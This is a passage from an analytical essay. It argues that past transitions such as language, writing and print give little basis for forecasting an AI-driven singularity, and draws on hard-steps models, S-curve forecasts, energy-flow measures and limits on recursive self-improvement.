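Without the charts, the argument has two to four precedents: language, writing and, on some lists, printing and computing. These are not independent trials. Printing depends on writing, so part of what it achieved is the effect of writing on a larger scale.

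The precedents also come from lists of successes. The telegraph, telephone, radio, television and the knotted cords of the Inca were new channels too, but none of the accounts that list language or writing as a transition lists any of these separately. Estimating how often a new channel causes a jump requires counting the channels that did not cause one.

The small number of past jumps matters little if people understand the mechanism behind them. For example, people could work out that Gutenberg's press would make books cheaper without having seen several earlier presses. But the case for a future jump then has to rest on an understanding of AI, and the history of language and writing serves only as an illustration.

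Another problem is that people can only observe a past that led to people, which distorts what they can learn from it. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter, 2007) calls a step towards intelligent life "hard" if it would eventually happen given unlimited time but is unlikely in the time available. For example, rolling two sixes in a row is likely in hundreds of throws, but the chance in a dozen throws is only about one in four, so it would count as hard.

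Suppose that a planet stays habitable for a time T and that intelligent life requires *n* hard steps in order. On most such planets life never gets through them all. On the few where it does, the average date of step *r* is

r × T ÷ (n + 1)

Suppose a planet is habitable for six billion years and needs two steps, the first with an average wait of 100 billion years and the second with an average wait of a trillion. If both happen in time, they happen on average after two and four billion years. We therefore can't tell from the dates that the second step is ten times as hard as the first.

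Only beings with language can ask how likely language was to arise, so the fact that it arose does not show that such transitions are likely. Observers would look back on a regular series of successes even if life had failed almost everywhere else. This objection does not apply to writing, which people invented at least four times. It also concerns only whether a transition happens, not how much faster things go afterwards.

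Daniel Mills and colleagues dispute Carter's argument. In *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, they argue that there may have been no hard steps. A trait can look unique because other lineages that had it died out and left no trace, or because the first lineage to evolve it took all the available space. Humans may have made their own intelligence look unique by driving close relatives to extinction. Intelligent life could also have evolved late because the right conditions came late. People need at least half of today's oxygen level, and the atmosphere has reliably had that much for only the last 9 per cent of Earth's history.

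Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, accepts that the planet changed slowly but keeps the hard steps. He adds delays to Carter's model, such as the roughly half a billion years between the first oxygen-producing photosynthesis and an atmosphere with lasting oxygen. The model then fits best with two or three hard steps, one of which is the set of traits that separates humans from other animals. Watson sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have appeared at any time in the last 500 million years. Finding planets with oxygen-rich air and other signs of photosynthesis would count against his account.

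Neither view helps much in predicting the next transition from the last few. If Watson is right, past successes were partly luck. If Mills and colleagues are right, each transition could happen only once its own conditions were in place, so a forecaster would have to study the conditions for the next one.

The debate also undermines the milestone charts. The five most popular candidates for hard steps, from the origin of life to *Homo sapiens*, are on average 840 million years apart and show no clear acceleration. Modis's milestones cover the same four billion years but cluster towards the end. Both patterns partly reflect how the events were selected, since some researchers require hard steps to be evenly spaced.

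### A faster rate can still be finite

Each past jump, if real, led to a new finite rate. Farming economies, for example, grew far faster than foraging ones, but then kept roughly the same pace for thousands of years. A mathematical singularity would require growth that keeps speeding up, which a series of separate jumps does not show.

Kurzweil replied to Kelly that he was comparing the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, a boundary that outsiders have great difficulty seeing past, and had never meant infinity. Smooth growth can create such a boundary once it reaches a large enough scale. When Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, doubled from 10,000 to 20,000 nodes in a year, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network doubled from 10 million to 20 million. Both doublings look the same on a logarithmic chart, but the second had much greater consequences.

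A finite jump could still produce a technological singularity, but only if it were too large for people to keep up with. Suppose that useful knowledge doubles every 20 years. If its growth rate rose tenfold, knowledge would double every two years, and schools and governments might keep up with difficulty. If the rate rose a thousandfold, knowledge would double every week. We cannot tell from the history of language and writing which to expect, because nobody has measured how much either raised the growth rate of knowledge.

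Growth may also slow down. Modis argues that natural growth follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling. An exponential curve exceeds the matching S-curve by 15 per cent only when the S-curve has reached about 13 per cent of its ceiling, so growth that still looks exponential could stop at about seven times its present level or go much further.

Modis's own forecasts show how hard it is to find the ceiling. He expected Internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off for a while at 33 per cent of the population, but by 2022 about two-thirds of the world was online. His 2012 S-curve put the next great milestone in 2033 and the following one in 2078. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he counted the absence of such milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018 as evidence against the rival exponential forecast. But his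 2026 list dates the AI milestone to 2023, ten years earlier than his S-curve predicted, and he now expects the next cluster around 2050.

Modis still thinks that change is close to its peak, partly because he dates the peak in world population growth to the 1990s and expects innovation to follow about 25 years later. That reasoning assumes that new ideas come from people. If AI systems can also produce them, the number of ideas depends less on the number of births.

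Korotayev accepts the accelerating curve but draws the opposite conclusion from Kurzweil. His formula for Modis's original list is

milestones per year = 2.054 ÷ (2029 − year)

The formula gives about one jump a century around 1829 and about one a year by December 2026, each supposedly comparable to the industrial revolution. Korotayev does not expect the formula to hold that long, and interprets the singularity date as roughly the point where acceleration gives way to a slowdown. *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* draws the same comparison with world population, which left its hyperbolic path in the 1960s. The curve fits the past equally well whether or not a slowdown follows, so it cannot settle the question.

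### Channels and processors

Speech, writing and print were new channels for carrying information, but human brains still interpreted it and worked out new ideas. The singularity hypothesis is mainly about a new processor, which would do that work itself, so the history of channels may be a poor guide to it.

The difference might make a future change larger than past ones. Suppose a researcher needs twelve months to make a discovery: four to learn what others know, six to think and two to wait for experiments.

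| What changes | Months per discovery | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | None |
| Learning from others becomes instant | 8 | 1.5 times |
| Thinking becomes 100 times as fast | 6.1 | 2 times |
| Both | 2.1 | 5.8 times |

Even a perfect channel leaves the researcher with eight months of work. A better processor removes a limit that speech, writing and print left in place, but the experiments still take two months. Unless they get faster too, the total speed-up cannot exceed sixfold.

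Transferring information and processing it are not entirely separate. Someone who multiplies large numbers on paper is using writing to think, and language may have changed the mind itself. Prokopenko and colleagues argue that a code and its interpreter have to arise together. That would make language a closer precedent for a singularity than writing, since writing relied on people who could already speak.

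The closest precedent may be the human brain. Kurzweil says that a few tens of thousands of bytes of genetic change separate people from their primate ancestors, mainly for a larger skull and cortex and a more useful thumb. If so, a small change in the processor eventually had enormous effects. But this is a single case, and the effects took a very long time to appear. People with brains much like ours lived for well over 100,000 years before farming, and their tools changed slowly for most of that time.

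A singularity of the kind Good and Vinge described also requires the new processor to design a better one. In his essay on The Technium, Kelly points out that a chimpanzee is far cleverer than an ant but cannot make a mind cleverer than its own. People might build a mind only as good as their own, or a better one that could not improve on itself. Kurzweil replied that chimpanzees lack the hands and brains for technology, while people were already simulating parts of the brain. Since then AI has begun to help build its successors, so Kelly's doubt is less serious than it was in 2006.

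Even if AI systems can keep redesigning themselves, each redesign could add less than the one before. If the first adds 100 points of ability, the second 50, the third 25 and so on, the machines keep improving forever, but the total gain never reaches 200 points. If each redesign adds at least as much as the one before, the total gain has no limit. Which case is closer to the truth depends on how quickly good ideas for improving AI run out.

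### Would anyone notice?

Kelly calls language "a singularity of sorts" and says the same of writing, but thinks the people who acquired them noticed nothing. He imagines cavemen around a fire 100,000 years ago, where one announces that they are talking and the others ask whether he has finished with his bone. Kelly expects the next transition to be similar, with life seeming ordinary for a hundred years while the rules change.

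People could plausibly have failed to notice the emergence of language if it developed over thousands of years, because nobody lives long enough to see such a change. They are less likely to have missed the change brought by printing, which spread within a lifetime. Whether people notice a transition seems to depend on how long it takes compared with a lifetime, so Kelly's prediction assumes that the next one will be slow.

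Past transitions were slow for reasons that may not apply again. A useful mutation spreads only as fast as its carriers have children, and literacy spread only as fast as children found teachers. Engineers can copy a trained model far more quickly, so AI need not take the 200 generations that writing took to reach most people.

The past jumps also give no reason to expect a fast transition. Companies need years to build power stations and chip factories, experiments take time, and people may be slow to change how they work or to trust a machine's results. These delays could keep a transition going for decades even if the software improved every month. A forecaster would have to study them directly to estimate the transition's speed.

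### Chaisson's ordinary singularity

In *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities* (2012), the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson uses "singularity" to mean any major evolutionary milestone, and calls the coming one "neither more nor less significant" than many before it. He measures how much energy flows through each gram of a system every second, and avoids measuring information, which he finds hard to define and harder to measure.

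| System | Energy flow (ergs per second per gram) |
|---|---|
| The Sun | 2 |
| Human body | 20,000 |
| Human brain | 150,000 |
| Hunter-gatherer society | 30,000 |
| Farming society | 100,000 |
| Early industrial society | 500,000 |
| Most developed countries today | 2 million |
| Jet aircraft | About 30 million |

On this scale, human societies advanced in three- to fivefold steps, and neither language nor writing has a step of its own. That fits Chaisson's view that no transition stands out. But energy flow is a poor measure of knowledge. A jet scores about 200 times as high as the brain of the engineer who designed it, and a computer chip would score lower if it did the same work with less power.

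Chaisson considers it inevitable, and "quite ordinary", that something will replace humanity as the most complex system known, though he allows that people might simply learn to live with their machines. His conclusion is less comforting than it sounds, because an event can be ordinary on the scale of the universe and still be the most important thing that ever happened to the people living through it.

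### The weaker conclusions that survive

History does count against the idea that today's rate of growth is a natural maximum. Growth in population and output has sped up greatly more than once, and better ways of sharing knowledge probably helped. That is a reason to take seriously the possibility that AI will speed it up again.

Writing and print transmit ideas, whereas AI could also do the thinking that produces them, so if human thinking has been the main limit on discovery, AI could have a larger effect than they did. This claim depends on how research works and what AI can do, not on when people began to speak or write. The past jumps are no basis for estimating the probability, size or date of the next one, or for thinking that it would keep accelerating on its own.
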